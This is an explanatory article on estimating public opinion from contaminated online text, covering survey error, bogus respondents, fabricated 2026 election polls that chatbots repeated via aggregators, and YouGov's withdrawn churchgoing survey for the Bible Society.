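# How language models should estimate public opinion from contaminated online text

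## What a question about public opinion asks for

Public opinion is how a population's views divide on an issue. Pollsters measure it by asking a sample of people a question and counting the answers. Many people now ask a chatbot instead. A chatbot runs on a language model, an AI system that learns to produce text from very large collections of existing text. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that about half of American adults use chatbots and that about 42% of users search for information with them.

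The text a chatbot draws on gives a distorted picture of the public. It includes invented polls, comments that software wrote under false names, and survey answers from people who clicked through for a reward. Even the honest posts come from a minority with unusual habits. Whether a model can still give a sound estimate depends partly on what the user wants to know, which the question seldom makes clear.

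Suppose someone asks "What do people think of assisted dying?" "People" could mean all adults in the user's country, its registered voters, or the much smaller group who write about the subject online. "Assisted dying" could refer to several proposals, and opinion may have changed since it was last measured.

The wording of a question alone can turn a majority into a minority. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that in 2005, 51% of respondents supported letting doctors provide dying patients with "the means to end their lives". Support was only 44% when the question described this as helping patients to commit suicide. In January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question included the possibility of thousands of casualties among American soldiers. Offering a list of answers also changes the results. After the 2008 election,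 58% of voters picked the economy from a list as their main issue, while 35% named it when they answered in their own words. Online posts are closer to answers given without a list, so a count of posts may differ from a standard poll even if every writer is honest and typical.

The date usually matters less than the population. Opinion on most issues is remarkably stable, according to Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024), though a dramatic event can shift it, sometimes only briefly. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rate any source of predicted percentages by the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate on average. For 44 questions from a weekly American poll, the result of an earlier wave, typically 12 days old, was as accurate as a random sample of 286 people. On a different and older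 set of surveys, another population's answer to the same question was only as accurate as a sample of 10. The two sets are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a slightly old poll of the right population is more accurate than a poll of a different one.

Once the population, the wording of the question and the date are fixed, the quantity to estimate is the *opinion distribution*, the share of that population holding each possible answer. For a question with three answers, it might be 40% in favour, 45% against and 15% unsure. "Most people oppose it" would then be false, because 45% is less than half, and "people are divided" would be vague.

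### How surveys measure it

The best starting point for a survey is a *probability sample*, which the pollster draws at random from a list covering nearly the whole population. Pew Research Center, for instance, writes to a random selection of American home addresses. An *opt-in survey* takes its answers from people who signed up themselves, usually online and for a reward. It costs much less, but it attracts *bogus respondents*, survey-takers, human or automated, who make no effort to answer truthfully. Mercer (2026) explains in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* that opt-in surveys attract them because a person can join as many as they like and collect a small payment for each, but cannot volunteer for a random sample.

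Both kinds of survey need *weighting*, a statistical adjustment that makes the sample match known facts about the population. Suppose graduates are 35% of the population but 50% of respondents. The pollster counts each graduate as 0.7 of a person and everyone else as 1.3. This corrects the share of graduates in the sample, but not any difference between graduates who answer surveys and graduates who do not.

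Even a perfect random sample will differ a little from the population by chance. The *margin of error* expresses how much:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of respondents who gave an answer, n is the number of respondents, and 1.96 is the factor for 95% confidence. With 1,000 respondents and a result of 50%, the square root is 0.0158 and the margin is 0.031, or about 3 percentage points. The pollster would report a range of 47% to 53%, and about 95 in 100 such samples would give a range that contains the true figure. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), adds that the margin is largest at 50% and that subgroups have wider margins. If 200 of the 1,000 respondents are Hispanic, the margin for that group is 6.9 points.

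Chance in drawing the sample is the only error that this formula covers. Pew Research Center lists three others:

- *Noncoverage error*: some of the population had no chance of being in the sample.
- *Nonresponse error*: certain groups were less willing to take part.
- *Measurement error*: respondents misunderstood the question or misreported their views.

Several studies suggest that the average total error is about twice what the published margin implies. No one can calculate the exact figure for a given poll, because the other errors can't be worked out from the sample size. The margin-of-error formula does not apply to opt-in surveys, because nobody knows each person's chance of taking part. Some opt-in pollsters publish a "credibility interval" instead. It looks like a margin of error, but AAPOR warns that it rests on assumptions that may be hard to check.

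Some opt-in surveys are still useful. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026), Courtney Kennedy, then its head of methods, accepts that opt-in and random-sample polls may give similar results for adults as a whole on a topic such as presidential approval. But the opt-in results are inaccurate for young adults and for rare behaviours. She also notes that some random-sample polls in recent elections were far off because of poor weighting.

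### Three routes to an answer

A language model can arrive at a figure for public opinion by recalling it, by looking it up, or by simulating the people concerned.

In recall, the model answers from what it learned from its training text. If it states the percentages it expects for a whole population, it gives a *direct estimate*. Bang and colleagues asked sixteen models, without web search, for direct estimates on 250 poll questions fielded after the models were trained. Depending on the model, the estimates were on average about as accurate as a random sample of 7 to 49 people. Even a sample of 49 has a margin of error of about 14 points for a result near 50%. Recall also makes it unclear which period an estimate describes. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues compared a 2019 survey with models whose training text ran into 2024 and 2025, and they could not tell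 whether the models reproduced the opinion of one period or a blend of several.

False evidence enters this route through the training text, much of which comes from the open web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that about 24% of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 11.6% on the best-connected sites and 27.5% on the least connected. This means software now produces a good part of the text from which later models will learn. The estimate doesn't measure how much false evidence that text contains, since a roofing firm can have a chatbot polish its home page without misrepresenting anyone's opinion, and a person can fake a hundred comments without AI.

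On the look-up route, the model searches the web and reports what it finds. When a real poll exists, this has a large advantage over answering from recall. On the 44 repeated questions, an earlier wave was worth 286 respondents, while the models that answered from recall were worth 18 to 86. But the model also repeats any errors in the page it reads, which may report an opt-in survey full of bogus respondents or a poll that never took place. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) traced fabricated election polls into chatbots' answers through *poll aggregators*, sites that list or average polls made by others.

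The remaining method is *persona simulation*, which pollsters also call "silicon sampling". A model answers as many invented respondents, and someone adds up the answers. The answers come from the same training text as a direct estimate, so false evidence in that text can affect them too. Ten thousand simulated answers reduce the random variation in the model's output but add no new information about the public, so a margin of error that treats them as 10,000 interviews is meaningless. Consulting several models is little better, since they share most of their errors. Kennedy reports that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement. If a company publishes simulated results without saying they are simulated, another model may look them up and cite them as a survey.

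### Contamination and self-selection

A collection of answers, comments or posts can misrepresent public opinion in two ways that people often confuse. *Contamination* means that some of the items do not come from real members of the population. The *contamination share*, written e below, is the fraction of such items. *Self-selection* is the distortion that arises because people who choose to speak differ from those who do not, and it can occur even when every speaker is real and sincere.

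South Korean news comments show that self-selection can heavily skew online text even when very little of it is fake. In *Disproportionate Voices*, Kim and Noh (2025) analysed 260 million comments by 6.2 million users of Naver News, the country's largest news site, from 2008 to 2020. The most active 10% of commenters wrote half of the comments, and the least active 50% wrote 15%, so the average commenter in the first group wrote about 17 times as many as the average commenter in the second. The imbalance was greatest on political news and rose during presidential elections. Frequent commenters were also more hostile. Kim and Noh checked for users who repeatedly posted near-identical text and found too few to change the result. A model that treated each comment as a vote would count some real people many times and leave out readers who never comment.

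In a 2020 survey, 70% of American social media users said they never or rarely posted about political or social issues, according to Pew Research Center's *70% of U.S. social media users never or rarely post or share* (2021). The political leaning of the minority who post more often can shift much faster than the public's. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) found in national survey data that posting on Twitter, now X, swung by nearly 50 percentage points from Democrats to Republicans between 2020 and 2024. The electorate moved by only a few points, so treating the platform as representative of the public would have greatly overstated the change in public opinion.

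Collecting more data does not fix this. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys in India with the official count of people who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. The larger survey, which did not use a probability sample, had a median of 25,000 respondents and missed the official figure by 37 points on average. The smaller one had 2,700 and missed by 14. The larger survey also had narrower confidence intervals, despite its larger error.

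For contamination there is a simple equation. Take a question with a yes or no answer, and assume for the moment that the real voices are typical of the population. Then:

measured share = (1 − e) × true share + e × share among the fakes

If 40% of the public favours a proposal, 10% of the answers are fake, and all the fake answers are in favour, the measured share is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 100% = 46%, an error of 6 points. In general, the error equals the fraction of answers that are fake multiplied by the gap between the share in favour among the fake answers and the share in favour among the public. Fake answers that split exactly as the public does therefore cause no error, however many there are. If the fake answers in the example were random, with 50% each way, the measured share would be 41%, an error of only one point.

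In 2020 Pew Research Center found that bogus respondents made up 4% to 7% of the respondents from widely used opt-in sources, and that they tended to choose positive answers rather than answer at random. This distorts results most when the true share is small. If 2% of people hold a belief and 5% of respondents are bogus and say yes to everything, the survey will show 6.9%, more than three times the true share.

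One can also solve the equation for the true share by subtracting the fakes' contribution from the measured share and dividing by 1 − e. This requires knowing both the contamination share, e, and how the fakes answered. If a detector supplies only e, the true share could still take a range of values.

The assumption that real participants are typical of the public is often false. When it is, the "true share" in the equation must be replaced by the share among the real people who took part. Suppose that 40% of the public favours the proposal, but only 34% of the real participants do. With the same 10% of fakes, all in favour, the measured share is 40.6%. That is close to the public's 40%, and removing every fake would make the estimate worse by lowering it to 34%.

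Something close to this happened in a survey of 11,114 people that Mercer analysed, taken just after the American presidential election of 2024. In that survey, 18% of respondents said yes to at least one trap question, such as whether they had ever visited the International Space Station. Before any screening, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were tied at 48% each, close to the actual result, in which Trump led by about 2 points. Removing the respondents who said yes to a trap question gave Harris a 3-point lead, and using an automated screening service gave her a 6-point lead. Mercer concludes that Harris voters were over-represented among the genuine respondents, and that bogus respondents who claimed to have voted for Trump had hidden this imbalance. If we ignore the weighting, the equation implies that the bogus respondents favoured Trump by roughly 14 points, since they made up 18% of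 the sample and turned a 3-point Harris lead into a tie.

That lean would not help correct another survey. When Pew asked earlier about the 2020 election, the opt-in respondents who said yes to nearly everything claimed to have voted for Joe Biden, by margins of 34 to 51 points. Mercer thinks it plausible that many of them name whoever won.

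## The fabricated election polls of 2026 that chatbots repeated

In 2026, at least two American firms, Median Strategies and Wedgewood Polls, published election polls without interviewing anyone. The main poll aggregators excluded Median Strategies but kept Wedgewood Polls in their tables for about four months. Chatbots quoted Wedgewood's numbers to people who asked about the midterm elections.

### How Wedgewood passed for a pollster

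Wedgewood first appeared in June with a poll of Louisiana's Senate primary. FiftyPlusOne, an aggregator started about a year earlier by former staff of the polling site FiveThirtyEight, wrote to ask who was behind it. Wedgewood gave two names, according to Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*. FiftyPlusOne confirmed that one of the two had worked in polling before and studied Wedgewood's statement of methods in detail. Nothing looked odd, because pollsters do sometimes leave an employer and pay for a few surveys of their own to build a reputation. When the New York Times made separate enquiries, Wedgewood explained how it drew its samples, contacted people, weighted the results and paid for the work, according to Greenwood (2026), in *'It's Misinformation'*.

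Both then listed the polls, as did VoteHub, Decision Desk HQ and Nate Silver's Silver Bulletin. *The Polling Pretenders* (LoGiurato, 2026) reports that the numbers also went into averages used by CBS News, NewsNation and The Hill.

The contamination equation from the previous section applies to such averages, with polls in place of respondents. If one of five equally weighted polls is invented, e, the invented share, is 20%, and an invented result 10 points away from the average of the real ones moves the overall average by 2 points. If the invented poll is the only poll of a primary, e is 100%.

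At least one candidate believes the fake numbers hurt her. In late June, Wedgewood published a poll that put Mallory McMorrow, then running in a Democratic primary in Michigan, in single digits. She told Greenwood's readers, through a post on X, that her fundraising "dried up" afterwards and that reporters began calling about her leaving the race. She later withdrew. Her account can't establish how much of this the poll caused, since a campaign already losing support would have had similar trouble.

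After Wisconsin's primary for governor in August, the Milwaukee columnist Bruce Murphy called Wedgewood's poll "biased if not fake", but noted that it had come closer to the result than the real polls by Marquette and State Navigate. Judging pollsters by their accuracy in that race would therefore have ranked the invented poll first rather than exposing it.

### The inquiry into the raw data

In October a trusted source gave FiftyPlusOne evidence that Wedgewood was making up its data, which earlier tips had lacked. The aggregator asked for the individual answers from the firm's latest poll, on the Mississippi Senate race, and Radcliffe and colleagues received them on 15 October. They were already wary of this poll because it put the Republican senator Cindy Hyde-Smith only 4 points ahead and came out hours after a prominent forecaster surprised election watchers by moving the race from "safe"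 to "likely" Republican.

The data were suspiciously clean. Before any weighting, 67% of the supposed respondents were white and 31% Black, fairly close to a reasonable estimate for the state of 60% and 37%. The poll also had a low *design effect*, a measure of how heavily a pollster had to weight the sample:

design effect = average of the squared weights / (average weight)²

This figure equals 1 if everyone counts the same. In the earlier example of a sample with too many graduates, it is 1.09. A real survey usually has to correct several imbalances, which raises the figure. It was 2.4 for confirmed voters in the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey, and only 1.18 for Wedgewood's poll. A low value is a reason to look more closely, but a real pollster can get one from an unusually well-balanced sample.

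Better evidence came from the way the survey platform numbers its records. Wedgewood said it had used Pollfish, which recruits people through web advertisements, rewards sites and mobile games. FiftyPlusOne paid Pollfish $900 for 600 interviews on the same race. It had no interest in the result and only wanted to see what a genuine file looked like. Two columns mattered:

- *The respondent's identifier.* In about half of the rows this was a plain string of digits, and in the rest the digits followed a hyphen.
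- *The interview's identifier.* This number, in the billions, rose almost perfectly in step with the time at which people submitted their answers.

Pollfish confirmed that its files should look like this, and data from another pollster who had used the platform followed the same pattern. The identifiers in Wedgewood's file did not. This was a good test because it did not depend on whether the poll's results were plausible. Someone who invents a survey can copy the state's racial balance from a census table and the likely result from other polls, but would not think to imitate the quirks of a supplier's numbering.

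Radcliffe and colleagues asked Wedgewood for comment on 20 October and gave it until midnight. The firm replied in a statement on X that it had no real data behind "the vast majority" of its releases and had wanted to test how easily an invented pollster could gain a following. It claimed to have run one genuine survey, in Nebraska, which members of the public had paid for. The head of data science at another aggregator had contributed his own money to it.

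There is reason to doubt Wedgewood's explanation. *How Wedgewood's sham polls fooled the media* (Roth Smith, 2026) calls the timing of the announcement suspicious, and Wedgewood kept quiet until FiftyPlusOne confronted it. Its statement also accused the aggregators of failing to vet it, but FiftyPlusOne and the Times had both asked questions and received false answers.

### Why the same questions stopped Median Strategies

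Those questions had worked two months earlier. In August, Median Strategies published at least three polls, on the Democratic primary for governor in Wisconsin, the governor's race in Nevada and the mayoral race in Los Angeles. The Los Angeles poll put Mayor Karen Bass about 12 points ahead of her challenger Nithya Raman. Bass's campaign shared it as evidence of momentum, and the California Post covered it. Within days the firm admitted to the Los Angeles Times that the results were fake and called the project a "social experiment". A 21-year-old recent graduate later told The Guardian he was behind it, according to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America*.

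The New York Times, RealClearPolitics and FiftyPlusOne never listed these polls, for reasons given in *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026). Median did not say who ran it, and its statement on the Wisconsin poll omitted where its list of voters came from and which company had done part of the fieldwork. Median did not reply when the Times and FiftyPlusOne asked for more information.

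"This is an industry built on trust," Mary Radcliffe, FiftyPlusOne's head of research, told Peoples and colleagues. She said Median might have gone undetected if it had invented plausible answers. Wedgewood had already done so, and its polls were in FiftyPlusOne's database at the time.

AAPOR (2026) condemned both firms. In its August statement on Median, it acknowledged that invented polls can be hard to identify and advised journalists to ask about methods and take special care with "novel or unexpected" results. In October, the day after Wedgewood's admission, AAPOR (2026) condemned the "continued fabrication" of polling data.

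The advice about surprising results would have helped little in these cases. Median's Wisconsin poll showed Francesca Hong leading David Crowley by 23 points, in line with the general belief that she was the favourite, but Crowley won by half a point. Wedgewood's Mississippi poll matched a rating change forecasters had announced the same day. Anyone inventing a poll can start from the conventional view, so a model that discounts only outliers will accept most careful fakes.

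### How the numbers reached chatbots

Innovating for the Public Good, an American advocacy group, was already collecting chatbots' answers about the midterms when Wedgewood confessed. It had commissioned the digital arm of Dewey Square Group, a consultancy, to ask seven services common voter questions about 63 competitive races for the House, the Senate and governor. The questions came from Google's autocomplete suggestions. The project gathered 151,872 answers between 24 July and 20 October, and the group searched them for Wedgewood's polls.

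The study found 869 answers that quoted a fabricated poll, about 1 in 175. These answers concerned 15 of the 63 races and appeared on 83 of the 85 days of data collection.

| Service | Answers quoting Wedgewood | Share of the 869 |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 298 | 34% |
| ChatGPT | 258 | 30% |
| Claude | 147 | 17% |
| Perplexity | 79 | 9% |
| Google Search | 41 | 5% |
| Google AI Mode | 33 | 4% |
| Gemini | 13 | 1% |

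Of 122 answers on Georgia's races, 34 described Wedgewood's poll as the most recent one and 23 mentioned its sample size. None of the answers the group reviewed questioned the pollster. Quoting the sample size may have made matters worse, because it makes an invented poll look precise. The margin-of-error formula gives 4 points for a reported sample of 600, even if nobody was interviewed.

None of the answers cited Wedgewood's own website. The numbers came through aggregators, most often 270toWin (cited in 481 answers), followed by Pollsmax (465), RealClearPolling (261), PollingSource and Decision Desk HQ (144 each), Call The Map (135), PoliAgg (127) and FiftyPlusOne itself (97). Only 72 answers cited none of the eight.

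These figures add up to 1,854 citations in 797 answers, so an answer that cited any of the eight sites cited 2.3 of them on average. Every table had copied the poll from the same firm, so citing several was no better evidence than citing one, even though it looks like confirmation to a user or to a model checking its own work.

The count of 869 probably understates Wedgewood's influence, because it includes only answers that quoted a Wedgewood poll as a data point. A chatbot that reported only a polling average would have passed on the fake numbers without naming their source, so a search for the firm's name would miss that answer.

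The counts by service are weaker evidence because Innovating for the Public Good does not report how often each service quoted polls of any kind. If Gemini rarely quotes polls, its 13 answers don't show whether it screens them better than Copilot. A fair comparison would divide each count by the number of answers in which that service quoted any poll.

Page Gardner, the sponsor's founder, is also an advocate on this issue, arguing that AI systems should not provide simple facts about elections if they can't get them right. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 5.1% of answers in an October sample contained a clear factual error, and that Claude and Copilot produced three quarters of those errors. These figures depend on someone's judgement of what counts as an error. The Wedgewood count depends less on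 judgement, since it mostly requires finding a pollster's name in a text. Gardner planned a final report in early November with more than 300,000 answers. The Wedgewood count stops on the day of the admission, so it can't show how quickly the services stopped quoting the polls.

### What models search for

A second study, *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026), helps explain the differences between services. Every day from 17 October to 3 November, Miyazaki and Thompson put one simple question to five AI models for each of the 35 Senate races. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, along with the web searches and citations behind them.

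Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini hardly searched for polls. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth were to the candidates' websites, while more than half of Claude's were to news. A model that seldom looks for polls has few chances to repeat a fake one, which may partly explain Gemini's low count in the other study.

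It does not explain ChatGPT's 258. The discrepancy most likely comes from the wording of the questions. Miyazaki and Thompson asked an open-ended question and let each model select what a voter needed to know, whereas the larger audit's questions included who was projected to win, and polls are an obvious source for answering that. How often a service repeats fake polls therefore depends on what users ask as well as on how it chooses sources.

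Wedgewood's numbers reached all seven services in the audit, even though most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when they answered the same question on the same day. Different websites had copied the same releases, so the variety of sources gave little protection.

Some models cited Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, more often than any poll aggregator. A price of 65 cents on a candidate winning means, roughly, that traders put the chance of a win at 65%, not that 65% of voters support the candidate. A candidate with 52% support in reliable polls could well trade at 80 cents, so a market price cannot stand in for an opinion distribution.

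The market price is not independent of the polls either. Peoples and colleagues found that the price of a Bass victory on Kalshi rose from about 63 to 65 cents within fifteen minutes of Median's fake Los Angeles poll. On Polymarket, a rival exchange, about twenty accounts bought thousands of contracts in her favour within six minutes of the post. Two cents is a small change, and Median's Wisconsin and Nevada polls produced no visible movement. Still, a chatbot that checked the Los Angeles poll against the market would have compared it with a price the poll had just helped raise.

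### What a pollster should disclose

Under AAPOR's Code of Professional Ethics and Practices, pollsters should publish details of each survey with its results, including who paid for it and who carried it out, the exact questions, the population, how the sample was recruited and from which supplier, the dates, the number of interviews and the weighting. Members should also let others examine the data on request. FiftyPlusOne based its own standards partly on this code, and also requires pollsters to label any work for a campaign or party. It does not require pollsters to be accurate, because its models can adjust for inaccuracy, but firms must be able to convince it that they are real.

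| Item | Median Strategies | Wedgewood Polls | What a model can check by searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the survey | Not stated | Two names, given on request | Whether the people exist and have published polls before |
| Who paid | Claimed to take no campaign or party money | Answered the Times's question | Campaign spending records |
| Source of the sample | Voter list and one supplier unnamed | Named Pollfish for the Mississippi poll | Whether the supplier exists, but not whether it did the work |
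| Methods and weighting | Statement with gaps | Full enough to pass review | Whether the details are present and consistent |
| Individual answers | None supplied | Supplied in October | Only if the pollster has published them |

The check in the first row would have been enough to exclude Median, and a model could have done it without help. The firm's website was also little more than a week old, and a model can often find out a site's age. For Wedgewood, only the check in the last row worked, and only because FiftyPlusOne could compare the file with a real one from the same supplier. In principle, an AI agent could write to a pollster, question the supplier and buy a control survey. But an ordinary chatbot answers in seconds, and FiftyPlusOne's control survey alone took four days.

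In August, FiftyPlusOne found a different kind of problem through spending records. On 9 June, James Fishback's campaign for governor of Florida had paid The Public Sentiment Institute $1,575 for polling. The next day the firm released a poll of that race without naming a sponsor. It later admitted that in one survey it had switched some respondents from a rival, Jay Collins, to Fishback because it thought Collins's support looked too high. The interviews in that survey had taken place, and a full statement of methods might not have revealed the change, but a model could look up the payment in a public record.

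These checks all relied on evidence held by someone other than the pollster. Pollfish knew how its files should look, and the campaign had reported its payment. A pollster's own account of its methods is much easier to fake. The newsletter Strength In Numbers (2026) warns that AI tools have made it trivial to fabricate a poll's paperwork, including the tables that break results down by age or party. A long methods statement from an unknown firm should therefore add little to a model's confidence.

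A missing statement is more informative, though it does not prove fraud. Peoples and colleagues note that real pollsters often release results with minimal information, and that contests such as midterm primaries may have few reliable polls or none. A model that ignored every poll with incomplete disclosure would lose some genuine evidence, and in some races all of it. FiftyPlusOne keeps polls from certain firms that answer its questions but do not name their sponsors, and treats all of those polls as partisan. A model could similarly report such a poll and state what is missing, but leave out a poll when nobody can tell who conducted it.

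### Why a withdrawn poll stays in circulation

After the admission, the Times, FiftyPlusOne and Silver Bulletin removed Wedgewood's polls, and Decision Desk HQ took 17 of them out of its averages. Each aggregator keeps its own table, so deleting the polls from one doesn't remove them from the others. Only FiftyPlusOne and Decision Desk HQ were among the eight sites that chatbots had mainly cited for the fake numbers. At most 241 of the 869 answers cited either one, and many of those also cited another table. The corrections at 270toWin and Pollsmax mattered most for chatbots.

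Even where a Wedgewood poll has been deleted, a model that reads the corrected table gets no warning that anything was wrong with the poll. If the model then finds the number in an old news story or social media post, nothing in the table gives it reason to doubt the number. A visible notice is more useful. For example, the Times published an editor's note about what Wedgewood had told it, and a search for the firm's name can find that note.

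Some sites keep doubtful polls on purpose. FiftyPlusOne suspended another firm, Patriot Polling, over suspected undisclosed work for campaigns. It kept the firm's earlier surveys in its database, labeled "partisan", because they help explain what the averages showed at the time. This is reasonable for readers who see the label, but a model that extracts the percentages without it will present the polls as ordinary ones.

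The original evidence can disappear too. Wedgewood deleted its X account shortly after posting its confession there, and Median shut down the website on which it had asked people not to cite its polls. Morris (2026) mentions in *How FiftyPlusOne busted a fake pollster* that SoCal Strategies, another firm FiftyPlusOne investigated, deleted its entire internet history. Copies of a poll can therefore remain online after the only page on which its maker withdrew it is gone. *Strength In Numbers* urges social media accounts that collect polls to link to their sources instead of posting screenshots. A link at least allows a model to discover that the source is gone.

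Detection may also come too late. The firm Research 2000 supplied the website Daily Kos with a fabricated daily measure of President Obama's approval for over a year before anyone caught it. Four months is quick by comparison, but it covered most of the election campaign. Later models may learn a Wedgewood figure from text published in those months. Whether they also learn that it was false will depend on how often the retraction appears beside the number.

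## The withdrawn survey on churchgoing in England and Wales

The Bible Society, a Christian charity, published *The Quiet Revival* in April 2025 and withdrew it in March 2026. Unlike Wedgewood's polls, which had no respondents, the survey behind the report had 13,146, but enough of them were bogus to make its main finding unreliable.

YouGov, a large British polling company, had carried out the fieldwork. It uses an opt-in online panel, whose members earn points or other rewards for completing surveys, according to Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* (2026). For the Bible Society it questioned 19,101 adults in England and Wales in 2018 and 13,146 in late 2024. The share who said they went to church at least once a month rose from 8% to 12%, with the steepest rise among young adults:

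| Age | Monthly churchgoing, 2018 | Monthly churchgoing, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 4% | 16% |
| 25–34 | 4% | 13% |
| 35–44 | 5% | 8% |
| 45–54 | 6% | 5% |
| 55–64 | 10% | 8% |
| 65 and over | 14% | 19% |

Among young men the figure rose from 4% to 21%. In *Is there really a religious revival in England?*, David Voas accepted that the Bible Society had acted in good faith, but said it had not engaged with the large body of evidence for religious decline.

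### What the random samples showed

Much of that evidence comes from the British Social Attitudes survey, which selects households at random from a list of postal addresses and questions several thousand adults a year. The weekly figures below are from NatCen's *No revival in sight*, by the research institute that runs the survey. The monthly ones are from Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?*

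| Share attending Christian services | 2018 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults, at least monthly | 12% | 9% | – |
| Ages 18–34, at least monthly | 8% | 6% | – |
| All adults, at least weekly | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| Ages 18–34, at least weekly | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| Ages 70 and over, at least weekly | 14% | 11% | 9% |

For 2025, NatCen gives monthly attendance only among people who call themselves Christian. Among Christians aged 18 to 34, it was 26%. Since 25% of that age group identified as Christian, about 6.5% of all young adults were monthly churchgoers.

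In 2018, YouGov's figure for all adults was also 4 points lower than the random-sample survey's. Until 2020 British Social Attitudes sent interviewers to people's homes, and respondents may have exaggerated their churchgoing to them. The survey has since moved online, which could account for part of the fall from 12% to 9%. But the change of method can't explain the absence of a surge among the young, because their weekly attendance has stayed between 3% and 5% every year since the move.

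Chance is not a plausible explanation either. The 2024 survey included 736 people aged 18 to 34, so the margin of error on the 6% figure is about 1.7 points before allowing for weighting. YouGov's figures for the same ages were 13% and 16%.

YouGov's own data also contradicted the 2024 survey. The company supplied the online panel for the British Election Study, a larger, long-running academic survey. That study put monthly churchgoing at 6.6%, down from 8.0% in 2015, according to Humanists UK's *Religious revival claims fatally undermined by contradictory data*. Humanists UK campaigns on behalf of non-religious people and had an interest in the outcome, but the comparison is fair. It suggests that something went wrong with the 2024 survey in particular, beyond the general weaknesses of opt-in panels.

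Agreement from other opt-in surveys is weak confirmation of the Bible Society's claim, because they recruited people in similar ways and attracted the same kind of bogus respondent. Pew Research Center lists several that found unusual religiosity among young British adults, including a YouGov series in which belief in God among 18- to 24-year-olds rose from 16% in mid-2021 to 45% in January 2025. Anyone who checked the claim against these surveys could have been reassured. A model may not detect what the surveys have in common, because the descriptions of their methods typically don't make clear that the respondents had volunteered.

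### How the fraud got through

The Bible Society delayed publication by three months to examine the data, including the weighting, sampling error and changes in the panel, according to an FAQ quoted in Humanists UK's *Bible Society retracts false Quiet Revival claims* (2026). The society also "repeatedly sought and received assurances" from YouGov, as Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses* reports. YouGov rechecked the data when the report first attracted media interest and found no problem.

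YouGov found the problem only after re-analysing the responses with newer tools. Its *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study* says that the company had not properly applied some of its anti-fraud measures in 2024. As a result, the groups that the survey emphasised contained an unusually high number of fraudulent respondents, enough to make "a few points difference to the key result". YouGov took full responsibility and apologised. The Bible Society could not have repeated this check because it had no access to the fraud-detection systems, but anyone could have compared the survey with British Social Attitudes.

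YouGov did not say how many respondents were fraudulent, and it can't measure the full effect because some of its newer checks do not work on old data. The mixture equation from the first section gives an idea of how few it would take. Suppose that the true share of monthly churchgoers was still 8%, that genuine respondents were typical of the population, and that every bogus respondent claimed to go to church monthly:

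12% = (1 − e) × 8% + e × 100%, so e = 4 / 92 = 4.3%

This is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened. If only half of the bogus respondents had claimed to be monthly churchgoers, bogus respondents would have had to make up 9.5% of the sample to produce the same result.

Monthly churchgoing also rose among people aged 65 and over, from 14% to 19%, which fraud among the supposedly young does not explain. This age group is roughly a quarter of adults, so it contributes a little over 1 point of the 4-point overall rise. Fraudulent respondents have little reason to pose as pensioners. Part of the increase may come from the survey's complicated design, which YouGov names as the other factor affecting the result. The company had recruited extra churchgoers to study them in detail, then weighted them back to their share of the main sample. Churchgoing pensioners may also have become more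 likely to join the panel.

### Why small shares suffer most

The first section showed how respondents who say yes to everything inflate a small share, and random answers inflate it too. If 5% of respondents answer at random, half of them saying yes, a true share of 50% stays the same, but 8% becomes 10.1% and 2% becomes 4.4%. Random answers pull every result towards 50%, so rare behaviours and fringe beliefs look more common than they are.

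Comparing surveys over time can make this worse. Paul Williams, the Bible Society's chief executive, said there were no concerns about the 2018 survey. Equal contamination in both years would have made both figures too high but left the change between them roughly right. Because only one survey was faulty, the error appeared as a social trend. Sir John Curtice, a political scientist at the University of Strathclyde and NatCen, made the general point at a conference on religion and the media that "you cannot make a trend out of two time points."

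Opt-in surveys can inflate small shares. In 2023 a widely reported opt-in survey found that 20% of young adults in the United States thought the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the question to its own random-sample panel, the figure for young adults was 3%.

If the true share is 3%, the genuine opt-in respondents were typical, and every bogus respondent agreed with the statement, then the bogus share of the sample is e = (20 − 3) / (100 − 3), or 17.5%. This is also only an illustration, because nobody has published the number of bogus respondents in that poll, but other opt-in samples suggest that the figure is plausible for this age group. In a 2023 study that Mercer cites, 15% of opt-in respondents aged 18 to 29 said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, many of them about uncommon characteristics. In random-sample panels, only 1% to 2% of all respondents did. Pew Research Center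 also found that 12% of young opt-in respondents claimed to have a licence to pilot a nuclear submarine, compared with 1% of those aged 65 and over. If 15% of a sample agreed with everything and 3% of the rest held the belief, the poll would show 17.6%, which is 2.4 points below 20%.

### Why they claim to be young or Hispanic

Most of the 12% who say they can pilot a submarine are probably not mischievous 20-year-olds. Mercer thinks many bogus respondents also lie about their age or ethnicity, and he suggests two reasons. Researchers are always short of young and Hispanic respondents, so people who claim to be either qualify for more paid surveys. American surveys also often ask about Hispanic ethnicity in a yes/no question, so a person who says yes to everything is recorded as Hispanic.

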